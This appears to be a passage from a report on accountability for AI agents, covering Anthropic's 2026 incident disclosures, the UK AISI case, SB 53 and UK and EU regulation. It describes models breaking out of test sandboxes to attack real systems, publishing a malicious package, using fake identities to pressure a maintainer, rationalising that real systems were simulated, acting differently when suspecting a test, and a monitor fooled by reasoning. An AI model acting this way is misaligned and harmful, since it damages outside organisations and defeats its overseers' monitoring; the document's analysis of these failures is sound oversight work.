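Companies are most likely to leave their reasons for refusing a suggestion out of the record, because nothing visible happens when they refuse. For example, a retailer's customers might ask for an employee to approve every refund. The retailer might refuse because checking 1,000 claims a week would delay payments and encourage careless approvals, and instead offer human review of every denied refund. If it records that reason, someone can later check whether refunds stayed fast and whether the reviews took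 place. Without a record, the customers may reasonably conclude that nobody considered their request.

Employees need more than one workshop. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) proposes agreements that apply before, during and after deployment. Employers would first notify workers' representatives and identify the tasks and groups affected. During deployment, workers could test the system, get independent technical advice and challenge unrealistic targets. Afterwards, both sides would monitor errors, workload and whether the employer had kept its promises to move people into other jobs. Records of these steps may also help an employer meet any legal duty to inform or consult its workers.

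Detailed records can also discourage people from speaking. An employee may not criticise the agent if her manager will read the comment before her next appraisal. The retailer can keep comments separate from performance data, as the hospital did. It can also store names apart from the comments, so that an auditor can confirm that the participants were real without managers seeing who said what. If simulated stakeholders suggested any of the risks, the retailer should label those suggestions in the file.

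The number of accepted suggestions is a poor measure of engagement, since a retailer can adopt ten changes to the agent's greeting and ignore the one request to raise the standard for refusing a refund. The retailer should instead link every serious concern to a change or a reason for not making one, and send the result to the people who took part, since they are most likely to notice if they have been misquoted or something has been left out.

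## How Anthropic reported its 2026 agent incidents

A company also has to communicate after an agent does something the company did not anticipate in its risk assessment. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models entered the systems of real organisations during tests. It reported the first three within a week of finding them, but some had gone undetected for months, and it later withdrew much of its first explanation.

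All four cases happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into an invented company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside firm, built the exercises. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models attacked real systems. Anthropic had also switched off the cyberattack filters it builds into its released products for these tests.

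### When people found out

Anthropic started looking for incidents only after OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's response over the following week. Anthropic began its review, which covered 141,006 test runs, on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. By Friday it had found three cases, and on Monday it contacted Irregular and the three organisations.

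The fourth case appeared in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The table also includes a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

| | First three cases | Fourth case | AISI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happened | April 2026 or later; no date for each case | January 2026; day missing | 25–28 July 2026 |
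| Found | 24 July | August; day missing | 28 July |
| Affected organisations told | 27 July, but Anthropic had not reached one of them by 30 July; later date missing | After discovery; date missing | GitHub before publication; dates missing |
| Made public | 30 July | 9 September | 4 August |

The missing dates matter most to the organisations that Anthropic's models entered. The first two that Anthropic contacted had not noticed anything, so they depended on Anthropic to tell them. An intrusion in April would have gone unreported for about three months, and the one in January for at least six. Anthropic's wait over a weekend to notify the organisations was short by comparison, although a company whose passwords had leaked would still prefer to be told before the weekend.

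It is also unclear whom Anthropic counted as "affected". In one of the July cases, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and it used a password from one of them to enter the systems of a security company, one of the three organisations. Anthropic also notified the team that runs the package registry. Its July account does not mention notifying the owners of the other 14 systems, the people whose records a model had copied in another case, or any regulator. In September, Anthropic wrote that it had notified all affected parties, but did not list them. The organisations may have told their own users. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) noted that Anthropic did not name the three organisations, which protects them but prevents their customers from asking them about the incidents.

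The fourth case came to light because of an outside review. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search the test records in July, but the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered the gap in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for review by Claude, which found no further cases of similar or worse severity, though there may have been milder ones.

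The incidents were discovered late partly because monitoring was inadequate. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, Anthropic admitted that its earlier security work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had generally checked only a sample of the records afterwards.

### How the explanation changed

The September assessment corrected more than the number of cases.

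| Subject | 30 July | 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Three cases, six test runs | Four cases, seven test runs |
| Earliest case | April | January |
| Main cause | Closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models' behaviour | An operational error that exposed a fault in the models' behaviour |
| Why the models continued | They believed, "arguably reasonably", that real systems were simulated | They interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and were reckless |
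| The newest model stopped by itself | A reason for cautious optimism | Possibly luck, since it mostly continued when Anthropic replayed the run |

In July, Anthropic had relied largely on what the models wrote in their reasoning. Mythos 5, the model that published the package, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence from the run in isolation to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence only about 1% of the time. It could evidently recognise a real system but seldom did so while working on the task. Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on Claude's statements.

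A customer who read only the July account could have concluded that closing the internet connection would solve the problem. But if Anthropic had waited until September to publish, other companies would not have had the warning that prompted them to check their own tests. Anthropic could have avoided most of this conflict between warning early and explaining the cause accurately by publishing the facts in July without settling on a cause. It did label the account as its current understanding, and by 31 August it was describing faults in the models' behaviour as well as in its security.

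The September assessment also includes details that make Anthropic look worse. The company trained two versions of Mythos 5, but only the first version's training included exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. Anthropic released the second, partly because employees found it more usable, and now considers leaving out those exercises a mistake. The company also found that one of its monitoring systems would probably have missed the Mythos 5 case. The monitor flagged about 50% of the model's actions when it could not read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real.

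On 10 September, Anthropic added a note correcting two errors in the assessment. The malicious package had been available for less than an hour, not about 90 minutes, and one model had entered one neighbouring system, not several. Anthropic stated both the original and corrected details, which lets people who relied on the first version see what changed.

Anthropic also now asks outside testers to state in each prompt which systems are in scope, and to give boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"), because a claim can become false without anyone noticing. The retailer could make the same mistake by telling its refund agent that it is in a test system and then accidentally connecting the agent to live payments. Testers also have to check that the environment is sealed before each evaluation and monitor the run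 as it happens, because an agent may not follow its instructions.

### Two accounts of the AISI case

AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and ended every run within an hour of the alert. Before publishing the report, AISI worked with GitHub, which hosts the project, to notify the users the model had contacted.

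AISI reported its own mistakes alongside the model's conduct. It had not built monitoring for the evaluation, and it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. Some prompts had led the model to think the task had no permitted solution. But the model sometimes behaved the same way when it had what it needed to solve the task properly, so these prompts do not fully explain its conduct.

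Anthropic's first response focused on testing. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes the company as calling for a broader conversation about how to evaluate agents safely. On 23 October, Anthropic and AISI each published an analysis of the model's behaviour.

AISI and Anthropic count the same events differently. AISI reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs across several models, or about 8%. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports them in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about 21%. The other affected run involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's figure is more useful for judging Mythos 5, even though it looks worse for the company.

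AISI and Anthropic also describe the effects differently. In August, AISI had found no evidence of real-world harm but said that some actions had a limited effect. In October, AISI (2026) stated that the incident caused no real-world harm, while Anthropic wrote that the actions "impacted real people and organizations". Both statements can be true, since the maintainer had to deal with malicious code and fake accounts even though the attack failed. An incident report should describe such effects instead of leaving readers to interpret the word "harm".

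Anthropic and AISI disagree mainly about why newer models attacked less often in simulations. Anthropic's September assessment attributes the improvement in its models mainly to better training. AISI's full investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the improvement in one later model, Opus 5.5, may come partly from the model suspecting that it was being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) also presents this as the point on which the two organisations differ. Both explanations could be partly right, but a customer would want to know how much of the improvement will remain in ordinary use.

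The two analyses are not fully independent, because the researchers shared and discussed their findings. AISI and Anthropic therefore both arranged to give METR access to the records. Anthropic's agreement with METR for its own four cases initially ran for eight weeks and allowed employees to share confidential information.

### Meta and Google

Meta and Google confirmed similar events. The Meta case became public through a report by The Information that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing. Reuters relayed the report on 5 August, in a story that AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) links to. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) covers Meta's confirmation. The Indian Express reported Google's confirmation in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

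The number of cases a company discloses depends partly on how hard it looked, so a buyer should ask each company how many test runs it examined, over what period and by what method.

### How the incidents affected the risk rating

Anthropic publishes a rating for the risk that its models cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, raised the rating from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incident disclosures. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives the reasoning.

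On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed the fourth case and withdrew its July explanation. On 22 September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low". The August report may already have allowed for the more serious explanation, which Anthropic had begun to describe that month. Still, the decision would have been easier to follow if Anthropic had stated what evidence would move the rating to the next level.

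In November, Anthropic also rated Claude Mythos 5.2 as low risk. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports the company's claim that the model is less likely to leave its test environment. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives the figures. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, and counted how often each model used passwords or files from outside it.

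| Model | Scenarios in which it used something from outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall from 39% is large enough to matter, but the difference between the last two models is negligible. These figures are more informative for a deployer than the "low" rating, which refers to catastrophes and does not mean that a model is unlikely to enter one company's database.

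However, Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version considered that it might be in a test in 96% of cases. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a narrower measure from Anthropic's audits. In 43% of the audit records, tools that examine the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a specific choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5.

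A simple formula shows why this matters:

overall rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Here, s is the share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test, a is the rate at which it crosses the boundary in those scenarios, and b is the rate in the others. Suppose, for illustration, that the model suspects a test in 90% of scenarios and never crosses the boundary in them. An overall rate of 3.1% would then mean a rate of 31% in the other 10%. If suspicion makes no difference, the rate is 3.1% in both groups of scenarios.

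It is uncertain whether models behave better or worse when they suspect a test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models generally did not attack when they suspected their behaviour was being tested. But in Anthropic's simulations, models took severely harmful actions only after concluding that the systems or people around them were fake. Models may behave better when they think someone is judging them and worse when they think nothing is real. cheema criticises the system card for estimating neither the direction nor the size of the effect on Mythos 5.2. Until Anthropic does so, deployers should treat the 3.1% as a comparison between models under the same test conditions, not as a forecast for their own systems.

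### What California's SB 53 requires

Anthropic largely chose the form and timing of its public accounts. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53, 2025) sets some minimum duties for developers of "frontier" models, which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, such as Anthropic, have additional duties.

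| Document | What it must contain | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report to California's Office of Emergency Services | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model | 15 days after discovery |
| Urgent notice to an appropriate authority, such as the police | The incident, if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours after discovery |
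| Public transparency report | The model's intended uses and restrictions, among other things; large developers add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model |
| Summary of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, sent to the Office of Emergency Services (large developers only) | What the developer concluded about the models it uses itself | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it has given the Office in writing |

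The Act took effect on 1 January 2026. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers. A December 2025 federal executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order cannot repeal them. Anthropic's September system cards still refer to its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with the Act. A company relying on these deadlines should check for later court rulings, federal laws or amendments.

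The duty to report applies only to a "critical safety incident", which the Act defines narrowly. There are four kinds:

- access to or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
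- a model's use of deception against its own developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

None of Anthropic's four cases clearly meets this definition. Anthropic reported no injuries or damage on that scale, and it found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions. In the AISI case, the model deceived a software maintainer, not its developer. A regulator with the full records might disagree, but the published facts do not justify assuming that Anthropic had to file a report.

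If the July cases had qualified, a report would have been due by 8 August, 15 days after Anthropic found them. The January case shows a weakness in that deadline, because the 15 days start when a developer discovers an incident, and a developer that overlooks one for seven months is not late. Organisations that buy or test models can close this gap with contracts that require regular log searches as well as prompt notice.

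The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. That exception should make developers more willing to publish early findings and correct them later. However, the Act gives the public little access to incident reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish annual summaries, but these will be anonymised, so an organisation whose systems an agent has entered will still depend mainly on the developer to tell it.

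## What UK regulators expect before and after an agent launches

UK regulators mostly apply existing law to any company that offers or uses an agent, whereas California wrote a new law for the largest AI developers. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer protection law, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises financial firms, the Information Commission (ICO) enforces data protection law, and Ofcom regulates communications and online safety. All four belong to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The laws they enforce often require a company to show that it treated people properly, but seldom specify how much evidence is enough.

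### Autumn 2026

| Date | Regulator | What it published |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October | ICO | Data protection commitments from ten AI developers, and a call for evidence on agents |
| 19 October | FCA | Examples of good and poor practice in using AI, updated on 1 December |
| 30 October | All four | A joint statement on personal AI agents |
| 16 November | All four | A letter to ministers on the same subject |
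| 24 November | FCA | Its approach to agentic AI |
| 24 November | CMA | A statement on the UK launch of Muse, Meta's personal agent |

A personal AI agent acts for a consumer, for example by finding and booking a flight. The DRCF's joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), sets out how existing law applies to such agents and what each regulator was already doing about them.

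The DRCF's November letter (2026) was more critical. It told ministers what the regulators expect of firms that bring personal agents to market. It complained that firms' engagement had "not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators", although some had come forward early (quoted in Loosemore, *Latest Agentic Score*, 2026). A firm might discuss payments with the FCA but not tell the ICO that its agent reads customers' messages. Loosemore criticises the government for having no published position on agents that use public services for citizens. The regulators' work does not fill that gap, because getting a benefits claim wrong raises different problems from buying the wrong ticket.

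The ICO had already contacted several developers after reports of agents getting round safeguards, according to Heaton (2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*). Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

### The questions the FCA put to firms

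The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) is for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), the FCA worries most about agents that go beyond giving information and move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale.

Suppose a bank offers an agent that moves customers' spare money into a savings account each week. The left column below lists the FCA's expectations as questions. The answers on the right are suggestions, not FCA requirements.

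| What the FCA wants firms to work out | What the bank could show |
|---|---|
| How much autonomy does the system have? | It moves up to £200 a week between the customer's own accounts without asking |
| What risks does it create? | It may move money that the customer needs for rent |
| Can the firm control those risks in real time and under stress? | A minimum balance fixed in the payment software, and a drill in which staff stopped every transfer |
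| Is the firm dealing with a customer or with the customer's own agent? | A sign-in method that identifies the agent separately |
| What did the customer consent to, and what may the agent do? | A dated permission with a purpose, a limit and an end date |
| How does the customer get help if something goes wrong? | A staffed contact route, and figures on how quickly staff reverse mistakes |
| Should the firm accept payments that an agent instructs, or that come from a wallet an agent controls? | A written decision that covers who bears the loss from a mistaken payment |

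The fourth question is new for many firms because they may have to deal with agents they did not choose. A bank that has never deployed an agent still needs a policy for when a customer's agent requests a £5,000 transfer.

Some technology companies also need FCA authorisation, which is permission to offer regulated financial services. The FCA warned that a company that calls itself a technology provider may still need authorisation, and that a product may come within the rules as it evolves. For example, an agent might explain savings accounts at launch, recommend one after an update, and open one after a later update. The developer should therefore review both the legal position and the risk assessment whenever the agent changes.

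AI providers are also expected to give clear, consistent disclaimers about the limits of their models' financial information, and to back them with operational safeguards. The FCA review *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026) found that around 26% of consumers trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice. Few realise that they would have no formal recourse. Disclaimers should mention this, because "this is not financial advice" does not tell customers that they lack that protection.

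The trade press picked out two themes in the FCA's November announcements. The FCA warned that firms must communicate transparently (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations*). Six days later, it said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*).

### Customer outcomes and a named senior manager

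The Consumer Duty is a set of binding FCA rules that require firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and support their financial objectives. They must also monitor the results customers get.

Averages are poor evidence of this. Suppose 10,000 customers use the savings agent for a year. It earns 9,700 of them £30 each in extra interest, while the other 300 lose £45 each because a transfer triggers overdraft charges:

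(9,700 × £30 − 300 × £45) / 10,000 = £27.75

Even with an average gain of £27.75, the bank may have breached the duty if most of the 300 have irregular wages, because it could then have foreseen the harm. It should break the results down by type of customer and look closely at those who lost money.

The duty also covers whether customers understand what a firm tells them, and firms must test their communications where appropriate. The bank could ask a sample of customers whether the agent might move money they have set aside for Friday's rent, and rewrite the notice if many answer incorrectly.

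Under the Senior Managers Regime, each senior manager at a financial firm has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, the FCA can take action against the manager personally for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports the regulator's reminder that firms and their senior managers keep these obligations when they use agents. This applies even if the firm bought the system from someone else.

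A dated approval would help show that the manager took reasonable steps if it listed the test results they saw, the residual risks they accepted and the conditions for switching the agent off. A name on an organisation chart would not show this. The bank also has to decide whose area the savings agent falls in, since it concerns the heads of savings, technology and risk.

Neither regime applies to the clothing retailer, because refunding its own customers does not make it a financial firm. It is still subject to data protection and consumer law.

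### Data protection impact assessments

The UK GDPR, the main UK law on personal data, requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before using personal data in a way likely to create a high risk to people. The organisation must describe what it will do with the data and why, judge whether this is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to people and decide how to reduce them. If a high risk would remain, it must consult the ICO before it starts using the data.

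The law does not list every agent as high risk. The retailer should probably carry out an assessment anyway, because its agent reads private emails and decides whether people get refunds. If the retailer concludes that it does not need one, it should record why.

Unlike an ordinary risk register, an impact assessment concerns harm to people rather than to the company. A £40 refund to the wrong customer is mainly the retailer's loss. An email that discloses a customer's new address to a violent former partner would cost the retailer almost nothing, but could be the most serious entry in the impact assessment.

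The agent may also read more than it needs. A customer might mention an operation or a pregnancy when explaining a return, and the agent can settle the claim without storing either. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) compares agents to employees who should have access to information only on a need-to-know basis. The retailer could show that it follows this rule by keeping a list of the records the agent can open and a log of the ones it has opened.

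Organisations must review the assessment when the risk changes, for example if the retailer lets the agent edit delivery addresses. Where appropriate, they must also seek the views of the people whose data they use, and a customer workshop can help meet that duty.

UK law gives people extra protection when an organisation makes a significant decision about them entirely by automated means, including the right to have a person review it. It is unclear whether refusing a £90 refund counts as significant. Lewis Silkin's lawyers think the regulators require real human involvement in decisions with serious consequences, not rubber-stamping. An approval log showing that reviewers spent two seconds on each claim could therefore count against the retailer.

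More detailed rules are coming. The ICO's call for evidence closed on 20 November. Separately, regulations now require the Information Commissioner to prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to Digital Watch's *UK backs stronger cooperation on AI and frontier technologies at OSCE*. Until those rules arrive, Heaton points out, responsibility lies mostly with the business that uses the agent, not the company that built it.

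### What Meta had to tell Muse's users

The launch of Muse provides the most concrete account of what consumers need to know. The CMA (2026) explained that existing consumer law covers personal agents and set out what suppliers should do at each stage.

| Stage | What the supplier should do |
|---|---|
| Sign-up | Make people aware of the agent's risks and limitations |
| Use | Explain what could follow from giving the agent more access or autonomy, at the time the user makes that choice |
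| Control | Let users change these settings easily and tell them what effect the change will have |
| Terms and conditions | Match the marketing and the way the agent works, with no surprises about who is responsible if something goes wrong |

The last row would catch a common mismatch between advertising and terms. For example, an advertisement might say that an agent will "handle your bills" while the terms make the user responsible for checking every payment. The two are inconsistent even if each is clearly written.

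Meta told the CMA about its plans several weeks before the launch and, after discussions, changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer to consumers. The CMA's statement does not specify which terms changed, so other developers can't reliably copy them. The CMA has not approved the product and is still in discussions with Meta. It will review how Muse is presented and works in practice, and has said it will act if it has concerns. Lewis Silkin puts the maximum fine under consumer law at 10% of turnover.

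The CMA also encourages users to check their settings regularly and to start with limited permissions. People approve most of what agents ask for, so a supplier should not count on many users following this advice. The regulators have opened a public form for people to describe their experience of Muse and other agents. The responses could reveal problems that don't appear in a company's own logs, such as users not realising that a permission was permanent.

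### Law, guidance and inference

| Subject | Law | Guidance | Inference: a record that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer outcomes (financial firms) | Consumer Duty rules | The FCA's examples of good and poor practice | Results for each group of customers |
| Responsible person (financial firms) | Senior Managers Regime | The FCA's reminder that responsibility stays with the firm | A dated approval that lists the accepted risks |
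| Personal data | Impact assessment for high-risk uses | ICO guidance, with a statutory code to follow | A log of the records the agent opened |
| Consumer information | Ban on misleading claims and omissions; fair terms | The CMA's guidance on agents from March 2026 and its statement on Muse | Dated copies of sign-up screens, settings and terms |

A company does not automatically break the law by ignoring guidance, and it may still break the law while following it. The DRCF's foresight paper on agents is not a statement of policy, and the forum is not a legal entity, as its *Call for Views* makes clear. Any investigation or fine would come from one of its member regulators.

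### Testing with the FCA

The FCA also works with firms as they prepare to launch. In its AI Live Testing service, firms try AI systems in real market conditions with support from the regulator and its technical partner, Advai. The FCA (2025) planned two cohorts of about five to ten firms each. The first, which included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, began in October 2025, and the second in April 2026. The FCA's examples of applicants' ideas include financial advice, debt resolution and complaints handling, so the service covers more than agents.

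Participation is voluntary, and firms compete for places. According to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA publishes feedback statement on AI live testing service*, applicants need a working proof of concept and must be active in UK financial markets. *Live Updates*, a regulatory monitoring site, lists three phases: discovery, validation of the firm's testing framework, and tests of the system itself. The tests cover the whole system, including the AI model, its controls and the role of staff. For the savings agent, this would mean checking that the model predicts spending accurately, that the minimum balance works, and that staff can stop transfers.

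The FCA wants firms to find risks early and adapt their controls, and it wants to learn which methods of checking AI work in a particular market. It expected the process to take about 12 months and promised an evaluation report at the end. *AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA's October collection of good and poor practice, already draws on the live tests. It also uses examples from supervision and industry engagement, so it does not measure whether live testing made products safer.

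The firms in the tests are unlikely to be typical, since they volunteered and were then selected. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the FCA had detected failings in the use of AI at more than 200 financial companies. Two cohorts of ten would cover a tenth of that number. Consultation on the service also raised the problem that firms can learn little about models they buy from others, which a test with one firm can't solve.

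### Talking to all four regulators

The DRCF's Thematic Innovation Hub brought firms and the four regulators together to discuss agents. It opened in October 2025 with a call for views, then held a webinar, policy sessions and roundtables in London and Edinburgh. Participants included Salesforce, the travel company Skyscanner and the start-up Compostable AI. The call also invited academics and civil society groups, but the published lessons are mainly about what firms said.

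Firms did not have to demonstrate a product or submit test results. The hub therefore produced a list of problems and ideas, which the DRCF (2026) published in April:

- Agents act faster than people can review them. Firms could release capabilities in steps and monitor them in real time.
- An agent may continue after the user's purpose has lapsed. Permission could expire with the task, so that an agent looking for a mortgage stops once the customer has one.
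- Responsibility becomes unclear when one company's agent works inside another's systems. Participants suggested identity checks for agents and different degrees of accountability for each company.
- Duties should depend on what a system does and how autonomous it is, not on whether someone labels it "agentic".
- Small firms find data protection law time-consuming and want clearer guidance.

Expiring permissions are the easiest of these to implement and to prove. The retailer could give its agent access to an order only while a claim is open, and the log would record when access ended.

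Skyscanner and Salesforce both praised the exercise in the regulator's own publication, where companies' comments tend to be favourable. The hub's published account does not identify a product or rule that changed because of the exercise. Meta's revised terms are better evidence that talking to a regulator can change what consumers get. The FCA plans a further exercise, an Agentic Policy Sprint, for firms, policymakers and technology providers.

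### Why proof gets harder as autonomy rises

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills to examine how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. His review, published in July 2026, drew on 140 written submissions as well as meetings in the UK and abroad.

Mills describes autonomy using the same five role names as Feng and colleagues, but his "consultant" is the AI, which recommends while the person decides. A bank that reports a "consultant-level" agent to the FCA should therefore state who makes the decision.

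Mills argues that as AI takes on more of the work, questions about accuracy give way to harder ones about consent, accountability and redress. Accountability is harder to trace when models change and when firms depend on outside providers and other people's agents. Suppose a customer's own agent tells her bank's savings agent that her rent is due on the 28th, when it is due on the 21st. The bank's agent moves the money, and her rent payment fails. The bank's model provider also updates the model that week. To find the cause, an investigator would need the messages between the agents, the model version and the permissions in force at the time.

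Mills also lists outcome testing among the risks that AI creates or increases for firms. One difficulty is that a firm needs a comparison to judge whether an outcome is good. The bank could offer the savings agent to a random half of the customers who apply for it and compare the two groups' overdraft charges after three months. The results of pension advice may take decades to appear, and by then the firm will have replaced the model many times. The firm would have to rely on earlier signs, such as whether customers understood the charges.

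Mills expects that by 2030 AI may be the main way leading firms produce evidence of outcomes. This could help them examine every case instead of a sample. But a model that handles overdrafts incorrectly when it moves money may make the same error when it grades the result, so people still need to check some cases independently.

Other harms would not show up in any one firm's records. If many banks' agents rely on similar models, they might all move savings at the same time, even if each transfer suits the customer. Mills therefore recommends that the FCA use AI to look for patterns across firms. A bank can't reasonably prove that its agent is harmless to the whole market, and the regulator is better placed to check.

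### Whether principles leave firms guessing

Financial firms accept most of these principles but complain that they don't know what they must do to comply. TheCityUK, which represents the UK financial industry, told the Mills Review that its members need clarification on specific points about how existing frameworks apply. For example, a senior manager who must take "reasonable steps" can't tell from that rule how many tests to repeat after a provider updates its model. Managers who fear personal liability may reject a useful agent or commission paperwork that protects them more than it protects customers.

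However, firms are not asking for a detailed rulebook. UK Finance (2025), the banks' trade body, argued against premature regulation and guidance, and wanted any intervention to address specific uncertainties. Nobody who responded to Mills asked to replace the current system, and no firm argued for changing senior managers' accountability.

The FCA replies that principles let firms adapt as technology changes, and that it does not plan extra regulations for AI. Mills largely agrees, and recommends neither AI-specific regulation nor wholesale reform (Freshfields, 2026). He expects the FCA to provide clarity through supervision, authorisation and its AI Lab. His support is not entirely independent, since he helped to build the Consumer Duty while at the FCA, and Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) reports that the review followed MPs' criticism of regulators.

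The case for principles is strong where a detailed rule could require an unreliable safeguard. A rule requiring human approval of every action would be easy to follow and audit, but most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command. A duty to avoid foreseeable harm lets a firm use a more reliable safeguard and requires it to notice when the approval prompt isn't working.

The firms have a stronger case when they ask how much evidence is enough. The FCA's examples of good and poor practice partly answer this. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries a report by the law firm Latham & Watkins, says the examples help firms apply the existing framework. Regulators could go further without writing new rules by publishing worked cases that show which tests a firm ran, what the results were and why they were or were not sufficient. The CMA could start with the terms that Meta changed. At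 the hub, firms also asked for compatibility with the EU AI Act, which specifies records in more detail.

Small companies stand to gain most from such cases, because they are less likely to get a place in live testing or several weeks of discussion with the CMA before a launch. In the meantime, a company can write down how it interprets each duty before launch, ask the relevant regulator about any doubtful points and keep the reply. This record would show what the company knew and why it thought its precautions were adequate, though it won't bind the regulator.

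## The records the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act specifies which documents a company needs to prove that it assessed an agent's risks, who has to write them and, for some, how long to keep them. UK regulators seldom specify how a company should prove this. An amendment in July 2026 postponed most of the EU duties, so as of 6 December 2026, a company that uses an agent to screen job applicants does not yet need most of the documents.

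The Act's word for the developer is "provider", and the Act has separate rules for the company that trains the underlying model. It also covers companies outside the EU if people use the AI system's output in the EU, so it can apply to a British retailer that refunds customers in Ireland.

### How the Act classifies an agent

The Act defines an AI system as one that works with "varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as decisions, that can influence its surroundings. The Act has no separate category for agents, but *AI Agents Fall Under Existing AI System and GPAI Rules*, a third-party summary of official guidance, reports that they meet this definition.

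The Act's requirements for an agent depend mainly on the use its developer intends. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or if its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes hiring, credit scoring and some insurance pricing, but not shop refunds. An L4 agent that pays refunds therefore faces lighter requirements than an L1 tool that ranks job applicants and leaves every decision to a recruiter. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's draft guidelines say that human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk.

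Suppose a logistics company in Hamburg buys a screening agent from a software firm and receives 600 applications for warehouse jobs. The agent reads each application, looks up the applicant's professional profile, emails follow-up questions and scores the answers. It invites the 20 highest-scoring applicants to interviews, and a recruiter can change the list.

The Act exempts some systems with a purpose listed in Annex III if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task. A tool that only converts CVs into one format could qualify. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as someone's likely performance at work, so the screening agent can't qualify.

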